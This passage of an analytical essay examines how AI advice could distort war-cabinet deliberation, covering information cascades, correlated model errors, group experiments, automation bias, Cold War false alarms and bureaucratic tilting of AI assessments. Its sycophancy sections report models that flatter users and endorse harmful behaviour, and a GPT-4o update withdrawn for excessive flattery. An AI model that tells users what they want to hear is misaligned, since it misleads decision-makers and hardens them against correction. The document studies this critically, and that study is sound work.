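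A model asked to summarise the Chiefs' paper would probably have repeated "fair chance", because the paper left out the three-in-ten estimate. A summary of the official file would also have missed Rusk's military judgement, because he had not written it down. Such a summary would have omitted some of the most important doubts, and its use of "fair chance" would have looked like independent support for the Chiefs' paper it was repeating.

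If Rusk kept quiet because he thought he lacked the standing to question serving officers, he might have felt even less able to question a system apparently trained on the whole of military history.

But several of the doubts were written down. A model with access to Mann's, Bowles's and Schlesinger's memoranda could have presented them together. It could also have checked the fallback plan, under which defeated exiles would escape to the Escambray mountains and fight on as guerrillas. Any map would have shown that the mountains were about 80 miles from the new landing site, across swamp. Whether AI narrowed or widened the debate would have depended heavily on which files the CIA gave it. The CIA kept the State Department's own Cuba experts out, so it might well have restricted the software too.

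### A cascade in numbers

Advisers can also suppress useful evidence even when they are neither afraid nor trying to flatter anyone. In an information cascade, each speaker follows earlier speakers and ignores their own evidence, which can be sensible for each of them. Economists worked out the theory in separate 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

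Suppose seven advisers must judge whether an adversary will back down if attacked, and that yes and no are equally likely at the outset. Each adviser has separate evidence and is right 70 per cent of the time. If they all write down an answer before talking and the majority decides, the group is right whenever four or more of them are right. The chances of exactly four, five, six and seven correct answers are:

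35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³ + 21 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3² + 7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 + 0.7⁷ = 0.227 + 0.318 + 0.247 + 0.082 = 0.874

Now suppose an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time answers first and predicts that the adversary will back down. The first adviser's evidence suggests the opposite. The AI's answer favours backing down by 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. The adviser's evidence counts against it by 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. Dividing 4 by 2.33 gives odds of 1.71 to 1, or a 63 per cent probability, that the AI is right.

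The first adviser therefore agrees with the AI. An adviser whose evidence supported the AI would have said the same thing, so the second adviser learns nothing from the first one's answer and faces the same calculation. All seven follow the AI, and the group is right 80 per cent of the time.

The order could be reversed, with the advisers committing themselves before they see the AI's answer. A source's proper weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. That is 1.39 for the AI and 0.85 for each adviser, so the AI should count as about 1.6 advisers. This is enough to overturn a 4–3 vote but not a 5–2 vote. The group is then right if at least five advisers are right, which happens 64.7 per cent of the time, or if the vote splits 4–3 either way (32.4 per cent) and the AI is right:

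0.647 + 0.324 × 0.8 = 0.906

The 87 per cent benchmark is generous because it assumes that members write down their answers before they talk, which few cabinets do. People who speak in turn can start a cascade without any AI, because two opening speakers who agree will outweigh a third whose evidence differs. The first two speakers agree and are right 49 per cent of the time, and agree and are wrong 9 per cent of the time. They disagree the other 42 per cent of the time, and the next pair then starts afresh. With seven speakers, the group is right with probability 0.49 × (1 + 0.42 + 0.42²) + 0.42³ × 0.7, or 83 per cent.

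| How the group decides | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| Advisers commit first, then the AI's view is added with its proper weight | 91% |
| Advisers commit first, no AI | 87% |
| Advisers speak in turn, no AI | 83% |
| AI answers first | 80% |

Hearing from the AI first makes this group about three percentage points less accurate than it would be in an ordinary meeting. If the AI were right more than 87 per cent of the time, following it blindly would be more accurate than the advisers' secret vote, but it would still leave their knowledge unused.

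The larger danger in the example is that the president may take the advisers' unanimity as a sign of near certainty. If seven independent advisers all gave the same answer, they would be right 99.7 per cent of the time. In the cascade, the advisers always agree and are wrong one time in five. The president could therefore order an attack on evidence no better than the AI's first guess.

The 91 per cent figure depends on the AI making different mistakes from the advisers. The whole gain comes from the 4–3 splits, where the group follows the AI, which is right 80 per cent of the time, instead of the majority, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Questions that divide the advisers may also be hard for the AI, and if it were right less than 70 per cent of the time on those, adding it would make the group less accurate.

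People also don't behave quite like the advisers in the example. In a 1997 laboratory experiment by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, cascades formed in most of the rounds where they could. But Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of 13 such experiments found that the average player went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. The odds in the example are 1.71 to 1, so some of the seven would probably have stuck to their own view. That would have looked like a mistake given what they knew, but it would have helped the group.

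### Many advisers, few independent opinions

The AI does not have to be in the meeting for any of this to matter. Advisers who each consult the same model in their own offices will tend to make the same mistakes, which statisticians call correlated errors. The effective number of independent opinions among n advisers is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones. Seven advisers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 opinions. Adding people hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. The formula comes from averaging numerical estimates, so for yes-or-no votes it is only a rough guide.

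Measurements so far suggest that giving each agency a different model adds much less independence than the number of brands implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If that pattern holds, choosing the best available system for every agency would make their mistakes more alike.

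Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas independent models would have been wrong in about one in 5,000 unanimous answers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between four and six independent votes on the same kinds of task.

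*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested fifteen models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so an official who saw only the majority answer would have missed an available correct answer on about 14 per cent of questions.

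Judging sentences and answering legal questions are very different from predicting what an adversary will do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) came closer by asking three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 real forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three forecasts worth about 1.2 independent ones. That probably exaggerates the problem, because the study measured error as the gap between the forecast and what happened. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

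Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the crowd's forecasts moved no further towards the models' answers than the eventual outcomes could explain. However, the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the forecasters were unusually skilled. A separate comparison, covering only five topics, suggested that human forecasters had made errors on the same topics as the models before ChatGPT existed. This is plausible because models learn from what people write. If a model has absorbed the conventional wisdom in Washington, its estimate will add little to a discussion among people who already believe it.

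Correlated errors do not in themselves favour war, because a model may predict too little aggression, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's tournament, or too much, as Gemini did. Seven independent advisers might include one or two with each bias, and the others could outvote them. If all seven rely on the same model, the group adopts its bias and may overlook an attack or expect one that isn't coming.

### Experiments with human groups

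The most direct evidence on whether groups rely too much on AI comes from a criminal-justice task. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) recruited 326 online workers to predict whether real defendants would reoffend within two years. Ninety-three worked alone, and the rest formed 92 groups of two or three that had to agree on an answer in a chatroom. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that American courts have used. COMPAS is not a language model, and it was right in only 57 per cent of these cases.

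When the program was wrong, groups followed it 68 per cent of the time and individuals 53 per cent. Groups were also more likely to follow it when it was right. These effects largely offset each other, so groups were not significantly more accurate than individuals (58 against 55 per cent). Voting alone does not obviously explain the extra reliance, because if three people each independently follow a wrong answer 53 per cent of the time, a majority of them will do so about 54 per cent of the time. Something in the discussion, or in the need to agree, seems to have raised the figure.

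In the chat logs, many groups opened by stating whether they agreed with the machine, so its answer anchored the discussion. Others used its answer to settle arguments. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The rule that everyone had to agree probably encouraged this, but the National Security Council's Principals Committee has a similar consensus rule.

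The members of these groups were strangers earning about a dollar plus small bonuses, and nearly half of the groups had only two members. Chiang and colleagues also didn't test any groups without the AI, so the experiment compares groups with individuals and cannot show whether the AI narrowed the discussion.

AI advice does not always dominate. In *Competent but Rigid* (2023), Zheng, Ma and colleagues formed ten committees to rank student essays. Each had two English teachers and an AI, which a human operator controlled by fixed rules, and each member had one vote. The teachers valued the AI's opinion but treated it as secondary because it could not follow the discussion or take their arguments into account. Current language models can do both, so this source of resistance has probably weakened. The paper also cites an early experiment by Foster and Coovert in which a simulated agent's recommendations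 swayed a group of students whether or not the recommendations were true.

Researchers have also studied evidence that only one member of a group holds, which was a large part of the problem in 1961. In a "hidden profile" task, each member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985. Groups have generally failed at the task since then, largely because they spend their time discussing facts they already share.

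Two recent experiments added an AI facilitator to such groups and reached different conclusions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose among job candidates. In some groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against a hasty consensus, without knowing which candidate was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5 per cent of the groups with the AI and 32.6 per cent of those without it.

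In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. With GPT-4o as facilitator, groups brought up about three more facts than groups with no help, and everyone was more likely to contribute. Their decisions did not improve. The best city won in 23 per cent of these groups and in 31 per cent of the groups without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be chance. Based on the facts they had shared, 63 per cent of the AI-assisted groups should have chosen the best city.

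The facilitators differed in several ways, and GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o, but the groups' starting positions may matter more. Groups in the hiring task began in disagreement because each member's information pointed to a different candidate. In the city task, every member's information pointed to the same wrong city, and the facts that came up about that city influenced the choice more than facts about the others. A committee whose members have all read the same mistaken AI assessment would start like the city groups, for whom sharing more facts was not enough to correct the error.

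In the hiring experiment, Córdova and colleagues counted a group as right only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the AI made groups much more likely to agree unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore come from groups in which two members already had the right answer and the third came to agree with them. In both experiments, the AI ran the discussion and had no assessment of its own to offer.

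Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from panels of one, three or five AI systems, each right 70 per cent of the time. When guessing people's incomes, participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21 per cent of the time if three AIs were unanimously wrong, but 60 per cent of the time if one of the three dissented from the wrong majority. Two other tasks showed the same pattern. The researchers did not assign the disagreements at random, so the unanimous cases may have differed in other ways. Still, the result resembles Asch's finding that a single ally makes people less likely to conform, and it matters for any government that shows its officials several models side by side. The three AIs were variants trained on the same data, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

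### How much of groupthink survives

Janis treated the Bay of Pigs as a textbook case of groupthink, but other explanations fit much of the same history. Roderick Kramer, who reviewed the declassified records in 1998, argued that Kennedy was making a political calculation. Kennedy had attacked the previous administration for being soft on Cuba, and cancelling the invasion would have left him with more than a thousand angry, armed exiles and given his opponents a story to use against him. Notes left by Allen Dulles, the CIA director, suggest that the agency's leaders expected Kennedy to send in American forces once the landing was about to fail. If so, they were betting on the president's reaction more than deluding themselves about the exiles' chances.

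Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended, which makes it easy to find faults in the losing side's meetings, and laboratory studies have given his theory only limited support. He thought that cohesion was the main cause, but when Matie Flowers tested this in 1977, close-knit groups did no worse than others. Groups did better when their leader invited discussion, bringing up more facts and more possible solutions. Brian Mullen and colleagues combined such studies in 1994 and found that groups held together by personal liking tended to decide worse, while groups held together by commitment to the task tended to decide better.

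Historical studies have reached similar conclusions. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues used a standard set of ratings to compare accounts of several governments' decisions. They mostly agreed with Janis about which groups had sought consensus too eagerly. Poor procedures predicted this eagerness, but cohesion and outside threat did not. An earlier study of 19 American crises, by Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth, found that more faults in the deliberations went with worse outcomes for American interests and larger increases in international conflict. Critics objected that raters who know how a crisis turned out may see faults they would otherwise have missed.

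A weaker claim than Janis's survives. Groups often settle too early, neglect evidence that only one member has, and mistake silence for support, and these habits are associated with bad decisions. Robert Baron concluded in 2005 that the symptoms Janis described appear in all sorts of ordinary groups, including temporary ones whose members have no particular attachment to each other. Mutual dislike in a cabinet of rivals would therefore do little by itself to stop a shared AI assessment from narrowing their debate.

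## Deference to the machine and to the leader

When a leader and advisers work on a problem with an AI system, the advisers may defer to the system, which risks automation bias, and the system may produce answers that match the leader's views, which is sycophancy. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output when it is right.

### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

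In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn studied both errors with a simple military task. In 2022 they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an enemy. Participants learned to look at the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then completed ten rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds in each to identify an aircraft with some of its features obscured.

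After each answer, participants usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their minds. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. One of the nine conditions had no advice.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Those with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

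But changing an answer is only a mistake if the advice is wrong. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The curve shows who follows AI advice, but it doesn't show who follows bad advice in particular.

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separated the two. In May 2025, it gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure the two errors, it used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against what they saw.

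| | Comparable civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice from any source | 23% | 14% |
| Automation bias (followed wrong AI advice) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Algorithm aversion (rejected correct AI advice) | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper's text gives switching rates about half as high as its tables do, at 11.6 and 6.5 per cent, without explaining the difference.

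The percentages for automation bias look low partly because the AI was right in about half of the rounds they cover. In a separate analysis of rounds with wrong AI advice, civilians had an estimated 18 per cent chance of following it, and cadets had an 8 per cent chance. That analysis adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

The aversion figures are harder to accept. With 702 people each playing five easy rounds, and AI advice given in four of the nine conditions, about 1,560 easy rounds should have included AI advice. The table covers 1,592, so it seems to include all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct answer and the participant kept it. If so, the 45 per cent figure greatly overstates aversion and can't support the paper's conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias.

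The gap between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice is more convincing. Cadets also used advice sensibly. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was human made no significant difference to them. Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI may explain the cadets' behavior, but say they cannot prove it. The surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between.

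### What the task leaves out

The aircraft task is useful because every round has a right answer, which lets researchers tell sensible reliance from excessive reliance, but a cabinet deciding whether to attack has no right answer to check its decision against. Horowitz and Kahn describe the task as one for fairly junior military personnel "rather than elites working in the White House".

Some features of the experiment probably made people less deferential than a cabinet would be. Everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an official who opens an AI-written briefing often has no view yet to defend. The AI gave only a one-word identification, while a language model can write three pages of argument and answer objections. Participants also worked alone, and when Chiang and colleagues had people use a risk-scoring program, groups followed its wrong predictions more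 often than individuals did.

The experiment could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Such errors may matter more to a cabinet, which could overlook a warning because an AI summary left it out.

Experience with a system may also make deference worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with systems that were consistently accurate than with ones whose accuracy varied. The participants in the aircraft task had no time to build trust in this way, but a national security adviser who had read a system's forecasts every morning for two years and found nearly all of them right would trust it much more.

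Other differences point towards less deference. Ministers have more than ten seconds to decide, know far more about their subject than survey participants know about wing tips, and face enormous consequences if they are wrong. High stakes seem to make people warier of machines, at least in the one large military experiment on decisions to strike.

### Officers who prefer people, and officers who want proof

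*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system, according to its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they "found no evidence of automation bias in this context", and adds that a single study should be treated cautiously.

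The result shows that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine. It is weaker evidence on whether they would notice a machine's mistake, because a person can trust software less than a colleague and still trust it too much. The effect of detailed information is also unclear. According to the abstract, explanations made people evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, but a language model can produce a fluent explanation for a bad recommendation as easily as for a good one.

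An organisation can also impose deference that no individual feels. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who wrote the procedures are at fault. An experiment on individual judgement would not detect this kind of deference. A cabinet might impose it by requiring every options paper to start from the official AI assessment.

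In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what would make them trust AI. Future generals and admirals will come from the ranks of these officers. In October 2023, each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the army was using in a large war against a powerful enemy. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's accuracy, its independence from human control, the civilians it killed and the soldiers it saved. The officers then rated their trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

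Civilian deaths affected officers' trust in AI the most, with the highest number lowering it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted AI more if it contributed a lot to the mission and if international rules governed it. They cared little whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology, which mildly eases the worry that rivalry alone will push officers into relying on AI. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, "no matter how good it is."

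Despite the title, the survey described a technology used during a war, not software that advises on whether to start one. Lushenko argues that officers probably judge AI in similar ways at every level of war, but suggests that sceptics rerun the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. A more basic problem is that the officers knew how many people each system had killed and saved, while a cabinet that receives an AI forecast before a war has no such record. The survey also measured what officers said about trust, and people who say they distrust AI may still rely on it when they are tired.

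None of these experiments includes the fear of blame, which might lead a cautious official to follow a recommendation that he or she privately doubts. Officials who follow the AI and turn out to be wrong can blame the system, a defence they would not have if they had overruled it.

### Two false alarms and an airliner

Cold War warning computers and radars reported what was supposedly happening but did not offer advice. Their use still shows what can happen when people have only minutes to decide whether to believe a machine.

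On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had loaded a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack. According to a memorandum to President Carter in the Archive's collection, the system "properly and automatically" sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and that the president's airborne command post took off.

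NORAD needed about eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack. Relations with Moscow were fairly calm, so officers were sceptical from the start, and the radar stations they contacted had detected no missiles. More false warnings followed in 1980. According to Kimball, a military assistant telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. on 3 June and told him that NORAD's computers showed 2,200 missiles. Other accounts date that call to November 1979. Robert Gates, who had worked for Brzezinski, later wrote that Brzezinski received another call cancelling the warning a minute before he was due to ring the president.

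The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, at a much more dangerous time, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing. The cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

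Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even that the alarm was real. He also said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, as professional soldiers, had learned to give and obey orders. Most of this account comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. The decision to launch was not his, and nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done if he had reported an attack.

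The usual example of the opposite error is the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The official record only partly supports this account. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", which the crew had to judge for themselves.

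The crew misidentified the airliner within moments of its take-off. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that an operator picked up a military transponder signal from a plane on the ground at the same airport and wrongly attributed it to the airliner. The airliner's civilian signal did not correct the mistake, because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both kinds. A sailor checked the flight schedule but overlooked the flight, which was running late. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room questioned the report that it was an F-14 fighter.

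The crew contradicted Aegis most clearly about the airliner's altitude. Aegis correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but a crew member reported that it was descending. Three others also believed it was descending, although the investigators doubted that each had reached that conclusion independently. The captain gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

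The chairman doubted that knowing the correct altitude would have changed the captain's decision. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the aircraft had come from an airfield the Iranian air force also used and had not answered repeated warnings. The chairman was also defending an officer under his command and placing most of the blame on Iran, so his opinion is not neutral. But he did recommend that the system's large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which suggests that the crew may have misread the data under pressure rather than knowingly rejected it.

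General advice to trust machines less would have helped in the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, but might have made things worse on the *Vincennes* in 1988. In both false alarms, people had a second source because they could check whether radar had detected any missiles. On the *Vincennes*, the four crew members who thought the aircraft was descending had not reached that view independently, and no one had time to look at the original data again.

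Advice on whether to go to war is much harder to check. If an AI system forecasts that an adversary will back down after a limited strike, officials cannot check that forecast against radar before the strike. They could compare it with human intelligence, diplomats' reporting and other models, but all of these might rest on the same mistaken assumption.

### How a model learns to agree

Sycophancy is largely a by-product of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that training, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores new answers by how much people would probably like them. The developer then adjusts the main model to produce answers with high scores. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the main model learns to agree.

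Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and people choose that one 55 per cent of the time. A standard reward model turns this into a difference in score equal to the logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

In the usual mathematical description, this training then multiplies the odds that the model gives the agreeable answer by e^(0.20/β), where β measures how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, a common setting in one popular method, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that used to give the agreeable answer half the time would give it 88 per cent of the time. If β is 1, it would do so only 55 per cent of the time. Real training never reaches this theoretical result exactly, and developers can add rewards for accuracy or train directly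 against flattery.

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in real training data that one of the best predictors of whether people preferred an answer was whether it matched the user's views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

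Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others endorsed what users had done. On average, the models did so about 50 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. In another test, users described deception, irresponsibility or other harmful behaviour, and 47 per cent of the answers that took a clear position endorsed it.

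Reddit voters can misjudge right and wrong, and Cheng and colleagues note that their comparison reflects mainly American norms. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may flatter users less or more. The tests also concerned personal behaviour. An official is more likely to ask "will this blockade work?" than "was I right to be angry?", although a leader who has publicly committed to the blockade may implicitly be asking both.

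### What agreement does to the person who asks

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how an AI's agreement affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either endorsed their behaviour or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had made one version of the chatbot sycophantic and another not.

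The participants used a seven-point scale to rate how right they had been. Those who got the sycophantic response rated themselves 2.04 points higher in the first experiment and 1.04 higher in the second. Their willingness to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour was 1.45 points lower in the first experiment and 0.49 lower in the second. The sycophantic responses mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be part of the reason.

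People rated the sycophantic model's responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. These effects changed little when the researchers controlled for personality, attitudes to AI and other traits, so the data give no reason to think sophisticated users are immune.

Neither experiment included people who considered their dispute without an AI. The gap might therefore come partly from the critical version making people doubt themselves, not only from the sycophantic version making them surer. The conflicts in the live experiment were minor personal ones, such as a quarrel between flatmates, and very different from a dispute between countries over an island. The researchers also recorded what people intended to do, not what they did.

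Still, ending a crisis often depends on the kinds of steps that the participants became less willing to take, such as admitting that the other side has a legitimate complaint or giving something up to repair relations. Sycophancy does not always favour war, because a president who wants to stay out of a conflict will hear that this is wise. But if both leaders in a crisis consult agreeable models, each could become more certain of being right, making compromise harder even if neither model recommended force.

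### The president's private chatbot

AI systems that a government formally adopts may have testing requirements, logs and trained users, but a leader can avoid these safeguards by using a chatbot on a phone. Suppose a president spends the evening before a meeting discussing a planned air strike with a chatbot and finds its answers encouraging. The advisers who oppose the strike the next morning won't have seen the conversation, so they can't correct errors in the answers or point out how the president framed the question.

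The numbers from the earlier example of an information cascade show how much this could matter. Suppose the president starts out 60 per cent confident that the strike will work, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Two advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time and with separate evidence, say that it will fail. Each objection should divide the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33:

1.5 / 2.33² = 0.28, or a probability of 22 per cent

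Now suppose that the chatbot endorsed the strike the night before, and the president believes it gives an independent opinion that is right 80 per cent of the time. That multiplies the odds by 4:

1.5 × 4 / 2.33² = 1.10, or a probability of 52 per cent

The president now thinks the strike is slightly more likely to work than not. If the chatbot would have endorsed any plan the president described, its answer contained no information, yet it offset about three quarters of the two advisers' combined influence on the president's estimate.

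Partial sycophancy is more realistic. Suppose the chatbot endorses 90 per cent of good plans and 51 per cent of bad ones, the latter being the rate at which Cheng and colleagues' models excused people whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Its approval should multiply the odds that the plan is good by only 0.90/0.51, or about 1.8. Combined with the advisers' objections, that should leave the president about 33 per cent confident in the plan. An objection from this chatbot should divide the odds by 0.49/0.10, or 4.9, so the president should give its objections much more weight than its approval.

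Few people would make this calculation, and the experiments suggest that they would instead make the mistake of trusting a sycophantic model more, as participants did. A chatbot also has practical advantages over a dissenting adviser. It is available at any hour, never leaks to newspapers on its own initiative, and doesn't get impatient with repeated questions. The president can also keep rephrasing a question until the chatbot gives a more welcome answer, which is harder to do with a secretary of state.

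### An adviser with no career to protect

The opposing argument is that human advisers flatter leaders too, and have stronger reasons to. They want promotions, access and influence, and under some rulers they want to stay alive. Researchers who interviewed captured Iraqi officials after the 2003 invasion found that ministers and generals had routinely kept bad news from Saddam Hussein out of fear. A model can't lose a post or go to prison, so if a ruler asks it how many of the army's tanks work, and it has access to the maintenance records, it might give a figure that no general would dare report.

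Leaders might also find criticism easier to accept from software, because they can change course after a private conversation with it without losing an argument in front of the cabinet. They can easily ask it for the strongest case against a plan without offending anyone. Sycophancy in AI models comes from training, so developers can reduce it, but there is no known way to remove the ambition that leads officials to flatter a leader.

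The weakness of this argument is that the people around the machine have careers to protect. Frightened officials may enter false figures in the maintenance records, and the model will repeat them. Someone in the leader's office chooses the model and writes its standing instructions, and that person will know which answers the leader likes. A company that wants to keep a government contract also has reasons not to sell a president a model that gives unwelcome answers.

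A machine also loses nothing by objecting, which makes its objections easy to ignore. In 1961, Esterline and Hawkins showed how serious their doubts about the Bay of Pigs plan were by telling Bissell they wanted to resign, although even that did not stop the plan. A chatbot that lists seven risks for one plan will list seven for almost any other, so a leader soon learns to skip the list.

Both forms of deference can operate in the same meeting. A president who favours a strike might describe it hopefully to a model, receive its endorsement, and bring the printed answer to the cabinet as an outside assessment. Advisers who would have challenged the president's hunch may hesitate to challenge what looks like a machine's analysis, and so defer to the president while believing they are deferring to the evidence. Lushenko notes that leaders set the norms their subordinates follow in adopting AI,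 so an officer's trust in a system can be partly a performance for superiors.

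## Bureaucratic bargaining: whose AI speaks in the room

Most of the people who advise a leader on war also run an agency, and they bargain on its behalf. They often do this through paperwork, by releasing information late, withholding it, or writing options papers in which only one option looks sensible. Henry Kissinger joked that the classic version offered a choice between nuclear war, present policy and surrender. Officials also guard their agencies' roles. In Allison's account of the Cuban missile crisis, a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force over who should fly spy planes over Cuba helped delay the flight that found the missiles.

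Officials could use an AI system for the same purposes, and they would not need to alter the model to do it.

### Four ways to tilt an assessment

Suppose again that China has blockaded Taiwan, and the president wants to know whether Chinese ships would fire on an American convoy.

The forecast depends on the data in the system. The Navy might load years of records of Chinese ship movements while the State Department, worried about leaks, withholds its cables about what Chinese diplomats say in private. Without anyone falsifying anything, the system would then have plenty of evidence about China's capabilities and very little about its intentions.

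The wording of the question also affects the answer. If an official asks whether a new Chinese deployment could be preparation for an attack, the correct answer is almost always yes. If the official asks which of several explanations fits the deployment best, the answer may be that it is a routine exercise.

The agency that owns an AI system writes its standing instructions, decides who gets an account and keeps the record of its past mistakes. Other departments may see its forecasts but have no way to rerun them with different assumptions.

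Someone also has to choose which outputs go to the president. A model's answer to the same question often varies between runs, so an official who asks ten times and gets estimates between 20 and 60 per cent can forward the most convenient one. A human analyst would probably object to being asked the same question repeatedly.

### Project RYAN

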